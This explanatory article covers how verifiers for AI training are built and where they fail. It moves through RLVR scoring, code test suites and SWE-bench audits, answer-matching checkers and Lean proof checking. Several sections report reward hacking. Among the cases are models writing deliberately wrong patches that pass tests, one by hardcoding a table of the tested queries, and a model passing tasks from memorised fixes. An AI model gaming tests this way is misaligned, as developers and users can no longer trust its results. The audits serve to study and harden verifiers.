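# How verifiers for new domains get built, and whether AI can build them

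## What is a verifier, and why does training AI depend on one?

A verifier is a program, model or procedure that takes a task and a proposed answer and returns a score or a pass/fail verdict. Examples include a script that compares a pupil's sums with an answer key and a language model told to mark an essay out of ten. AI developers use verifiers both to measure finished models and to train new ones. In training, the model produces many answers, the verifier scores them, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

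Language models have improved fastest in mathematics and programming, where good verifiers already existed or were easy to build. Similar progress in other fields depends partly on whether someone can build verifiers for them, and on whether AI systems can do that work themselves.

Most verifiers in use belong to one of four families. *Tests* check whether an answer produces the expected result when run, or whether it matches a trusted correct answer (a *reference answer*). In *proof checking*, a program called a proof assistant confirms that each step of a formal mathematical proof follows from the rules of logic. *Reward models* are neural networks trained on human or model judgements to score answers. *Rubrics* are lists of written criteria, often weighted, that a person or a *judge model* (a language model that grades another model's answer) uses to grade answers.

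### One step of training

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model being trained, called the *policy*, samples answers, and each update makes the answers that an automatic verifier accepts more likely. *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training open models, introduced the term, and the Chinese company DeepSeek made the method famous with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 24?". The policy writes four answers, which differ because sampling involves chance: 408, 398, 418 and 384. The verifier compares each with the reference answer, 408, and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The training program then scores every answer relative to its own group:

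advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Here the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The update raises the probability of every token (word or word fragment) in an answer with a positive advantage and lowers it for answers with a negative one. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so a lucky guess after bad reasoning reinforces the bad reasoning too. To keep the policy from changing too abruptly, training caps how much any one answer can influence a single update and adds a penalty (the *KL penalty*) that grows as the policy moves away from a frozen reference copy.

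*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced this way of scoring as Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The older standard method needed a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead.

DeepSeek's first large demonstration, a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained on 32 questions per step and gave 16 answers to each. That required 512 verdicts per step, or about 5.3 million over 10,400 steps. The verifiers were plain programs. For mathematics, a program looked for the final answer in a fixed place and compared it with the reference. For programming contests, a program ran the answers against prepared test cases. Answers also earned a reward for following the required format. DeepSeek gave the model no worked examples of reasoning to imitate, but the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics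 contest, still rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Since the formula subtracts the group average, only differences between verdicts matter:

| Verdicts on four answers | Average | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

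In the bottom two rows, the formula gives zero divided by zero, and standard implementations set the advantage to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains. The policy therefore learns nothing from a verifier that passes everything or one that fails everything. It also learns nothing from a perfectly accurate verifier on a question that it always gets right or always gets wrong.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested this by training only on 190 mathematics problems that a small model had either always solved or always failed in 512 attempts. The advantages vanished and the KL penalty dominated the updates, so training mostly kept the policy from changing. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system, discards groups of attempts that all receive the same verdict and samples more prompts until each batch contains only questions with mixed verdicts.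 It reached the same performance sooner than it did without this filtering.

The limit also shows up in results. Noukhovitch (2026), in *Learning to Solve Hard Problems in RL for LLMs*, tracked 30 AIME questions through a training run. Questions that the starting model had failed in all 32 attempts mostly stayed unsolved, and most of the gain came from questions it could already solve sometimes. This pattern fits the missing-signal explanation well, but the evidence is indirect because the questions were used for evaluation, not training.

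### Two ways to be wrong

A verifier can pass a wrong answer (a *false acceptance*) or fail a correct one (a *false rejection*). Papers usually call these errors false positives and false negatives.

In the multiplication example, if the policy writes "four hundred and eight" and the verifier compares only digits, the answer scores 0 and the update makes a correct answer less likely. If the verifier compares only the last digit, 408, 398 and 418 all pass. Each gets an advantage of +0.58, so training reinforces the two wrong answers as strongly as the right one.

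Real verifiers have similar bugs. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors. It describes string-matching programs that treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers, and one mathematics checker that accepts answers off by one whenever the reference answer is 10,000 or more. Some judge models have approved a response consisting of a single colon.

The false-acceptance rate is the share of *wrong answers* that the verifier passes, and the false-rejection rate is the share of *correct answers* that it fails. It is easy to use the wrong base for either rate. The share of passed answers that are wrong also depends on how often the policy is right. Suppose a policy gets 10 answers in 100 right, and the verifier never rejects a correct answer but accepts 10% of wrong ones. It passes 10 correct answers and 9 wrong ones, so nearly half of the answers that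 training reinforces are wrong. For a policy that gets 90 in 100 right, the same verifier passes 90 correct answers and one wrong one.

Gupta and Joshi cite error rates for two verifiers on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no incorrect ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of incorrect ones. Researchers often combine the two error rates into one number, J, which is 1 minus their sum. J is about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the language model. A later section discusses how low J can fall before training fails.

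Both definitions also depend on what the designer counts as correct. If the program accepts a solution that reaches the correct answer, 408, through nonsensical working, that is a true acceptance when the designer wants only the right final number, but a false acceptance when the designer wants sound reasoning.

### Verifier's law

In a July 2025 blog post, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed a general rule for how AI training depends on verifiers. The *asymmetry* is that some tasks are much easier to check than to solve. The law is that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei breaks verifiability into five conditions. Sudoku meets them easily, but essay writing does not, because fact-checking an essay can take longer than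 writing it.

| Condition | Checking a sudoku | Fact-checking an essay |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good answer is | The rules settle it | People dispute vague or loaded claims |
| Fast: a verdict takes seconds | A program compares 27 rows, columns and boxes | Each claim needs a search for sources |
| Scalable: many verdicts at the same time | Run more copies of the program | Find more fact-checkers |
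| Low noise: the score follows quality closely | The same grid always gets the same, correct verdict | Checkers miss errors and doubt true claims |
| Continuous reward: answers can be ranked | Count the rows, columns and boxes that are right | Count the true claims, then argue about their weight |

A verifier must be fast and work at scale because training requires so many verdicts. A fact-checker who spent one hour on each essay would need more than 2,600 working years to deliver the 5.3 million verdicts behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Noise matters because training runs for so long against the same verifier. DeepSeek refused to use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies learn to score well with them without doing what the designers wanted, which is known as *reward hacking*. No rule could judge helpfulness and harmlessness, so the company used reward models for them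 when training the later DeepSeek-R1, but only in the last 400 steps of a 1,700-step stage, because longer exposure could lead to reward hacking.

Wei also points out that people can make a task easier to verify by doing work in advance. An answer key makes it trivial to check a contest answer, and a good set of test cases replaces most of the work of reading a stranger's code for bugs. Someone does this work once, and every later check takes little effort. Building a verifier for a new domain is the same kind of advance work, though for some tasks it saves little effort. A list of famous Dutch footballers helps to check answers to "Name a Dutch soccer player", but someone still has to look up any name that isn't on the list.

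Verifier's law is a conjecture about trainability. Wei gives no unit for verifiability and no derivation of the proportionality. His main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks that researchers proposed, and that most of these were easy to verify. But he also notes that a benchmark which is hard to verify would struggle to become popular, which biases the sample in favour of his conclusion. Factoring large numbers fits the short form of the law poorly, because anyone can check a factorisation by multiplying, but a wrong guess gives almost no information about how to guess better. The task meets four of the five conditions and fails the last, continuous reward, which suggests that this condition matters more than its place in the list implies.

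Evidence from 2026 mostly favours a weaker version of the claim, that easy checking speeds up progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong signs of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability. All three lean heavily on mathematics and programming, where automatic checking is easy. But developers also targeted those fields, and models began using more computation per answer in the same months, so the effect of verifiers is hard to isolate.

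Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from April 2026, compares software engineering tasks by the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. It gives one researcher's estimate that this length is about 20 times greater for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas than for a standard suite of tasks from the evaluation group METR. According to the post, easy checking helps during training, and it also helps when the model is working, because the model can write its own tests and keep correcting its mistakes. The post accordingly describes a large drop in performance from tasks that the AI can check for itself to tasks that only its developers can check, and a smaller drop from there to tasks that are hard for anyone to check.

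However, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that every capability the company can measure has followed the same rising curve, including "squishier" ones such as code quality. On its most open-ended coding tasks, the success rate of its model Claude reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, but Claude also judged the results. A capability that can be measured this way already has a verifier of sorts.

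How verifiable a task is also depends on the model attempting it. In the LessWrong post *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, each tried three times to reproduce one research experiment. Under pass/fail grading, almost every attempt by models before GPT-5 failed, and a model could not have learned anything from a group of answers that all failed. Counting how many of 14 requirements each attempt met showed steady improvement from GPT-3.5 onwards. In 2023 the task would have looked unsuitable for RLVR, although the problem was the quality of the attempts, not the task. This is a single task with a known solution, but it shows why partial credit can make a useless verifier useful.

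### Solving, judging and writing a verifier

Three abilities are easy to confuse. *Solving* a task means finding one correct answer. *Judging* means giving the right verdict on one answer. *Writing a verifier* means producing a procedure that gives the right verdict on every answer anyone might propose, including answers the verifier's author never imagined.

Sudoku shows that someone can judge answers correctly and still write a flawed verifier. A programmer who cannot solve a hard puzzle can still judge a finished grid, and can write a short program that checks every row, column and box for repeated digits. The program may judge a hundred honest attempts correctly, yet it never compares the grid with the clues printed in the puzzle. A policy that submits one memorised valid grid for every puzzle therefore scores full marks without solving any of them, though a person judging that grid would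 notice at once. Such flaws are dangerous in training because the policy tries millions of answers, and GRPO, as Gupta and Joshi note, amplifies whatever the verifier accepts.

People can also judge an output without being able to write a verifier for it. Most readers can tell whether a joke is funny, but few could state a rule that correctly separates all funny jokes from unfunny ones.

Computer scientists worked on this problem long before language models existed. In the 1990s, Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan studied *program checking*, in which a checker decides whether an untrusted program's output is right on one given input, without proving the whole program correct. The definition in *A Casual Tour Around a Circuit Complexity Bound* (2011) requires the checker to work for every program and every input, which makes checkers hard to design. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying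 Computations* (2013) considers algorithms that return evidence that each answer is right. For one complicated algorithm, the program that checks the evidence fits on a single page. One of the paper's authors used to argue that such checkers were simple enough to trust. The paper instead formally proves the checkers correct, which is possible only where someone can state mathematically what "correct" means.

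*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that language models' skill at solving and skill at judging are strongly correlated across tasks. Judging had a relative advantage on puzzles and mathematics but not on factual recall, a gap that a later section examines. Skill at writing verifiers has to be measured separately, and those measurements are recent. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an AI agent built a verifier that reached 70% of the quality of an expert's in 5% of the time, but it struggled to find the structural design decisions that had brought the largest gains. *Veritas* (2026) compared model-written verifiers with the official ones on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The model-written verifiers erred mainly by rejecting correct solutions, while the official ones more often accepted wrong ones.

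## How were test suites for code built, and what do they miss?

A test for a program consists of an input and the output that a correct program should give. Inputs are easy to produce, even at random. Expected outputs are harder, because they require a source of correct answers, which software engineers call a *test oracle*. For the main code test suites, the oracles were nearly all people, many of whom had done this work years earlier for other reasons.

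Programming was unusually well suited to building verifiers, partly because many tests already existed. Contest organisers have set programming problems since the 1970s, and their servers mark entries automatically against hidden tests. Software companies usually accept new code only once it passes tests, and public projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, store those tests beside the code. Running a program takes very little computing power, so a training run can include millions of checks. A correct program is also a better answer key than a list of answers, because it gives the right output for any valid input, including inputs nobody had thought of when the programmer wrote it.

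In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) chose code for their experiments on verifier errors partly because code verifiers can be highly accurate, but they warn that passing a finite set of tests does not establish that a program is correct on every input.

### Hand-written problems

Researchers used to grade model-written code mainly by comparing its text with a reference solution, often with BLEU, a score based on overlapping runs of words. This works badly because two correct programs can look nothing alike, and one wrong character can break a program that otherwise matches the reference. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, found that wrong programs from their model, OpenAI's Codex, often had higher BLEU scores than correct ones. They argued for running tests instead, since developers judge code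 that way.

The HumanEval benchmark has 164 short Python problems. Each problem gives a function's name and inputs, describes what the function should do, and has tests, 7.7 on average. The researchers wrote the problems by hand because Codex had trained on a large share of GitHub, which already held solutions to many published problems. They therefore also supplied the correct outputs. They built a sandbox, isolated from the host computer and the network, because a model's code might damage the machine that runs it. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each.

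### Contest problems and their accepted solutions

Writing problems by hand is slow, and training needs thousands of them. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, collected 13,328 training problems from the contest site Codeforces and from older datasets, and called the result CodeContests. The contest organisers had already written thorough tests, but Codeforces truncates tests longer than about 400 characters. The copied suites averaged only 12.4 tests per problem.

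The researchers filled the gap using correct solutions that human contestants had written. A program made a small change to an existing test input, such as adding one to a number or swapping two characters, then ran 30 of these solutions on the new input. If all 30 gave the same output, that output became the expected answer. Otherwise, the program discarded the input. It stopped after 200 new tests or 10 hours of processor time per problem. Requiring agreement helps remove inputs that break the problem's rules, since correct programs may give different outputs for those, but it doesn't catch a mistake that all 30 solutions share.

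For the problems reserved for evaluation, the researchers also required at least five hidden or generated tests with at least two different outputs among them, so that a program that always printed "YES" could not pass.

To measure the effect, the researchers read one passing program for each of 50 problems that a small model had apparently solved. With the copied tests, 62% of the passing programs were wrong, compared with 4% with the generated tests and the filter. In the same check, wrong programs made up 60% for APPS, another collection of coding problems, and 30% for HumanEval.

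The paper calls these figures false-positive rates, but they measure the share of accepted programs that are wrong, not the share of wrong programs that are accepted. With a million attempts at each CodeContests problem, a suite could reject all but a handful of programs, and most of those it accepted could still be wrong. The samples are also small, and the 4% figure represents two programs out of 50.

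The new tests were less effective at catching slow programs. Contest problems set a time limit, and if correct programs that exceed it also count as errors, the figure fell only from 88% to 46%. This is probably because it takes long inputs to expose a slow program. Codeforces cuts off long tests, and small changes to short inputs only produce more short inputs.

### More tests for the same problems

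One HumanEval problem asks for a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT wrote a program that found the common elements and sorted them, but then converted the sorted list into a *set*, a Python data type that does not keep its elements in order. The program passes these three tests from HumanEval and fails once a fourth is added:

| Input lists | Correct output | Program's output | Verdict |
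|---|---|---|---|
| [4, 3, 2, 8] and [] | [] | [] | Pass |
| [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2] | [2, 3] | [2, 3] | Pass |
| [4, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2, 4] | [2, 3, 4] | [2, 3, 4] | Pass |
| [6, 8, 1] and [6, 8, 1] (new) | [1, 6, 8] | [8, 1, 6] | Fail |

The first three pass by luck. Standard Python orders whole numbers in a small set by their remainder after division by eight, so 2, 3 and 4 come out in order. But 8 has a remainder of zero, so it comes before 1 and 6.

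The example comes from *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023), which introduced EvalPlus, a system that finds such inputs automatically. For each HumanEval problem, ChatGPT read the reference solution and suggested about 30 inputs likely to cause trouble. A program then altered these to make about 1,000 more. The model helped choose the inputs, but the expected outputs came from running the reference solution, which people had written, on each new input.

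This method depended on correct reference solutions, so the researchers rewrote all 164 and found defects in 18 of the originals. One function for checking dates rejected 31 December 1999 because its author had left out a pair of brackets, and HumanEval's own tests had not revealed the error. For 83 of the problems, the researchers also wrote rules about which inputs were valid, so that programs would not fail for mishandling invalid ones.

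The average number of tests per problem rose from 9.6, by the paper's count, to 764.1. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2% and ChatGPT's from 73.2% to 63.4%. The ranking also changed, with two open models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, beating ChatGPT on the extended tests but not on the original ones.

The sheer number of tests turned out to matter less than which tests they were. Liu and colleagues tried cutting the suite down again in several ways and measured how much of GPT-4's fall from 88.4% survived:

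| How they chose the tests | Tests per problem | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 764.1 | 76.2% |
| Enough to run every branch of code that the full suite runs | 11.3 | 86.0% |
| Enough to catch every wrong program by other models that the full suite catches | 13.8 | 78.7% |

Covering the code achieved little because a test can run a faulty line without giving it an input that exposes the fault. Knowing which mistakes models make was far more useful.

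A stricter suite is not always more accurate. Gupta and Joshi report a similar comparison for MBPP, a set of basic Python problems with three tests each. The original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that an extended suite rejected, but inspection showed that only about half of those programs were wrong.

### Tests from real bug fixes

HumanEval problems take a few lines to solve, while professional programmers mostly change large programs that already exist. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) evaluates that kind of work using tests that developers had already written. On GitHub, users report bugs and request features in *issues*, and developers propose code changes in *pull requests*. A careful developer who fixes a bug also adds a test to show that it is gone.

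SWE-bench started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. Its builders kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files. They then ran the new tests on the code before and after each fix, and kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

In each task, the model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, 438,000 lines on average. It has to write a *patch*, a set of edits to the code. The patch succeeds if the tests that used to fail now pass and the tests that used to pass still do. The best model in 2023, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

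SWE-bench uses tests written by the developer who fixed the bug, who was not trying to grade other people's solutions. The filtering guarantees only that the tests fail the old code and pass the developer's fix. Nothing in the process checks whether they give the right result on any other patch. In 60% of the tasks, only one test separates a fixed program from a broken one.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that the benchmark runs only the test files that the developer changed, so a patch can break something elsewhere and still pass. It describes an AI-written patch for SymPy, a mathematics library, that passed even though it did not raise an error that the developer's fix correctly raised.

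In 2024 OpenAI focused more on the opposite problem, correct patches that failed the tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes how 93 developers with Python experience screened 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers independently reviewed each task, and OpenAI released 500 that the developers judged sound as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new set, compared with 16% on the original, when using the best openly available software for letting a model navigate and edit code.

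The reviewers looked for tests that were too specific, issue descriptions that were too vague, and tests that failed because of how the computer was set up. All of these make models look worse than they are. Removing tasks with these problems does little about tests that accept wrong patches.

### Correct fixes that fail

Even the errors that the reviewers were looking for survived in large numbers. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI had audited 138 of the 500 tasks, choosing ones that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each, and a further team rechecked any problem they raised. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks:

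- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and insisted on details that the issue never mentioned. For a task from the code-checking tool Pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The issue does not give that name, so a correct fix that calls the function anything else crashes the tests.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and covered work outside the description. One SymPy pull request had fixed three separate issues. The task describes one of them, but the tests check all three.
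- The remaining 5.1% had assorted other problems.

The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model often failed, which can happen because a test rejects correct answers. But even if every other task were sound, 82 of the 500 tasks (16%) would be flawed.

These flaws become worse when a model has seen the answers. The tasks come from public code, which AI developers also use as training data. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Its GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from the web framework Django, require a parameter named `edit_only` that the issue does not ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from Django's release history, so it passed tests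 that would reject an otherwise correct solution written from the issue alone.

*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI programming, lists Claude Fable 5's score on the benchmark as 95.0%. That score is hard to explain by skill alone if 16% of the tasks are close to impossible. Either the model had seen some of the fixes, or it is better at guessing unstated requirements than OpenAI's reviewers expected.

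### Wrong fixes that pass

OpenAI's audit started from failures, so it could reveal little about wrong patches that pass the tests. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) looked for those directly. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote patches meant to pass a task's tests while leaving the program's behaviour wrong. If its first attempts failed, it saw the error messages and tried again, for up to three rounds. In the first version of the study, from June 2026, it succeeded on 14 of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, or 28.5%. Running the model cost about $6.

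Gupta and Joshi's survey cites this figure, but Rajan has since lowered it. The first version checked that the patches passed but didn't properly check that they were wrong. In three of the 14 tasks, the attacker's only passing patches reproduced the developer's real fix. Excluding those leaves 11 tasks, or 22.4%.

The revised study also tried a stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and a stricter definition of "wrong". A patch that behaves differently from the developer's fix may just be a legitimate alternative, especially if the difference appears only on inputs that nobody mentioned. The stricter count includes only patches that go wrong on an input that the issue itself states:

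| Attacker | Tasks beaten, counting any difference | Tasks beaten, counting only inputs in the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown up to 30 lines of the real fix | 57.8% | 21.8% |

Sonnet 5.5 beat the tests on 32.0% of tasks, by the looser count, when it wasn't shown the real fix. Estimates of the share of tasks with weak tests therefore range from about one in twelve to more than half, depending on who attacks and what counts as an error. These figures are shares of tasks on which at least one wrong patch passed, not false-acceptance rates. Tests that rejected 99 wrong patches and accepted one would still count as beaten. The 49 tasks come from only two of the benchmark's 12 projects.

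An attacker shows what the tests allow, which may differ from what models do when they try to solve the task. Rajan compared the results of 134 models and found that their pass rates were 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could beat than on other tasks of similar difficulty. Most of that gap seems to arise because some tasks are easier to pass, honestly or otherwise, so it is only modest evidence that weak tests inflate scores.

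Stronger tests give a more direct measurement. *SWE-ABS* (2026) added tests for code that the original tests never ran and for wrong behaviour that they triggered but did not detect. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed, about a fifth. Some of those patches may have been correct. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the researchers inspected their new tests and found that in 53 of the 500 tasks some were tied to details of the developer's own fix. They repaired or removed these before the main evaluation, but the episode shows how easily tests added to prevent false acceptances can cause false rejections.

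For training, the important number is how often a wrong patch earns a reward. Rajan found wrong fixes in 324 of 5,016 rewarded attempts (6.5%) in SWE-smith, a public collection of training data, and in nine of 384 (2.3%) in a newer collection from NVIDIA. In two of those nine, the tests covered only unrelated work the developer had bundled into the same pull request, so a patch could ignore the issue and still earn the full reward. Both rates are minimums, because the search would have missed some errors, and models rather than people judged which fixes were wrong. The rates are much lower than the attack rates, but they describe models that were mostly trying to solve the task. Training that rewards every passing patch could push a model towards the attacker's behaviour.

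### What replaced SWE-bench Verified

When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark that also takes its tasks from the history of real projects. The best scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro too, and its report, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. AI agents working with a human researcher identified 200 bad tasks, and a separate group of engineers identified 249. The two groups differed most over tests that check too little, which the engineers chose as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%.

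OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and blamed the reuse of developers' tests, because a developer writes a test to confirm one particular change, not to define what every acceptable solution must do. It now wants experienced programmers to write new benchmarks specifically for testing models, as was done for HumanEval in 2021.

Another team tried to repair the existing tasks and kept 642 of them in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), released in October. AI agents searched for defects, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours judging everything the agents flagged. To check each repair, someone solved the task again without seeing the original solution, which can expose tests that depend on unstated details. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the repaired tasks. This means few tests can still be rejecting correct solutions, but it also leaves the benchmark almost unable to distinguish the best models.

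Wrong solutions can still pass the repaired tests. Rajan attacked 100 of the repaired tasks with Sonnet 5.5, which made one attempt at each without seeing the tests and one after reading them. Its wrong solutions passed the tests on 23 tasks. One task required a program that rewrites search queries, and Sonnet submitted a table of the 16 queries in the tests with their answers. Another required a security option to reject untrusted arguments, and Sonnet's patch rejected only the two used in the tests. On 35 more tasks, a patch passed but the audit was inconclusive about whether it was correct.

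## How did mathematics become checkable by machine?

Mathematics, like programming, already had material for building verifiers. Textbooks, exams and contests supply many problems with known final answers, and a short program can compare a model's answer with the key. This method works only when the answer is a number or formula, and it doesn't check the reasoning. Checking whole proofs requires a proof assistant. Logicians and computer scientists have been building these since the 1960s, and AI systems now use them to solve famous open problems.

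### Answer keys

An answer-matching verifier extracts the final answer from the model's text, normalises it and compares it with the reference answer. Suppose the reference is 1/3 and a model ends its solution with "12/36" in a box. The program finds the box and strips out spaces and formatting marks, leaving 12/36. It then rejects the answer if it compares the text character by character, but accepts it if it compares the numerical values.

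Such rules seldom accept wrong answers but often reject right ones. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested three popular checkers on solutions by a strong open model. More than 99% of the answers that passed were correct, but on a harder set of problems the checkers passed only 78% of the correct answers.

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) found a way to measure false rejections without anyone grading answers. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or turning a fraction into a decimal, so any rejection of a rewrite is an error.

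| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Main cause of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Text normaliser from DeepSeekMath | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation (50% of failures) |
| Comparison as text, then as numbers, then by algebra | 87.3% | The program crashed and gave no verdict (all failures) |
| math-verify, set to read LaTeX, a typesetting language | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation (93%) |
| math-verify, set to read plain expressions | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation (74%) |

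The last two rows show the same software with different settings, and the two configurations disagreed on half of the cases. Most failures like these came from stray spaces and full stops, which are easy to fix, rather than from difficult mathematical notation, as earlier work had claimed. The second checker also produced the off-by-one error described earlier, because it allows a difference of 0.01%.

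Models don't produce these rewrites at the rates Xin used, so the table shows how brittle the checkers are, not how many correct answers they reject in practice. For that, Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in *TinyV* (2025), which found that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. *TinyV* also found that repairing false rejections sped up training and modestly improved the final average score, from 51.8 to 54.5.

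Better answer matching cannot help with a task such as "Prove that there are infinitely many primes", which has no final answer. A judge model can grade a written proof, but it can make errors. A proof assistant can check a proof without judgement once someone has written it in a formal language.

### How a proof assistant works

Lean, the proof assistant that AI developers use most, is also a programming language. This short Lean theorem states that if p and q are both true, then q and p are both true:

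```
theorem and_swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p := by
  intro h
  apply And.intro
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

The first line names the theorem, introduces p and q as propositions and, after the second colon, gives the statement. The symbol ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "implies". The other lines are *tactics*, commands that each change what is left to prove:

| Tactic | Effect |
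|---|---|
| `intro h` | Assumes p ∧ q and names the assumption h, leaving q ∧ p to prove |
| `apply And.intro` | Splits q ∧ p into two goals, q and p |
| `exact h.right` | Proves q from the right half of h |
| `exact h.left` | Proves p from the left half of h |

Some tactics search for a proof themselves. One of these, `grind`, can replace all four lines.

However they work, the tactics must produce a *proof term*, a complete record of the argument. LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* explains how Lean represents logic as data. A proof of "p and q" is a pair of proofs, and a proof of "p implies q" is a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q. The proof term for `and_swap` is therefore a function that takes a pair and swaps its two parts: `fun ⟨hp, hq⟩ => ⟨hq, hp⟩`.

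A small program called the *kernel* then checks that the term matches the statement. If the function returned the pair in its original order, it would prove p ∧ q instead of q ∧ p, and the kernel would reject it.

Since the kernel checks the finished term, nobody has to trust whatever produced it. Lecture notes from MIT classify both tactics and code written by language models as "untrusted search". The kernel's check makes Lean attractive as a verifier for training, because a model can try any guess and a bad one wastes only computing time.

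### From Automath to mathlib

The Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn began the first such system, Automath, in the late 1960s. It stored each proof as a term that a simple program could check. In the 1970s Robin Milner developed another system, LCF. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) recounts that Milner designed a programming language, ML, in which only the kernel, the part of the system that applies the rules of logic, could create an object of the type "theorem". Other code could make new theorems only through the kernel, so LCF didn't need to store proofs.

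Later systems descend from LCF and Automath. Isabelle, which Lawrence Paulson began in the 1980s, follows LCF. Coq, a French system from the same decade recently renamed Rocq, keeps proof terms, as Automath did. So does Lean, which Leonardo de Moura started at Microsoft in 2013.

A proof assistant is of little use without definitions. Before anyone can state a theorem about, say, prime ideals, someone must define them and everything they depend on. Since 2017, volunteers have been building mathlib, a shared Lean library. It contains more than 266,000 theorems and 127,000 definitions from 772 contributors, according to MIT's notes.

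Formalising definitions can take longer than outsiders expect. In the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which formalised a recent result by the mathematician Peter Scholze, a team of experts spent a month translating just the statement of one key theorem (Tan, 2026, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*). Every definition added to mathlib saves later users from formalising it themselves. The library also gave AI developers thousands of correct proofs to train on.

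### When the checker is wrong

Lean's kernel is a program and can have bugs, although Lean's website says it "guarantees absolute correctness". In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. The kernel accepted it, although it was wrong. de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel had skipped a check on one complicated kind of definition. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan used the same bug to write a short proof of "false", from which any statement follows. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of the report.

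Careful users recheck their proofs with a second, independently written kernel. The main such kernel, nanoda, had also accepted the bogus proof, but only in a week-old version. That version had an unrelated bug, which nanoda's developers had already fixed.

Paulson took the episode as evidence against proof terms, which use a lot of memory and exist partly so that other programs can recheck them. He knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Counterexamples appeared within days, when Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used a cybersecurity AI to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel and the independent checker nanoda caught every one.

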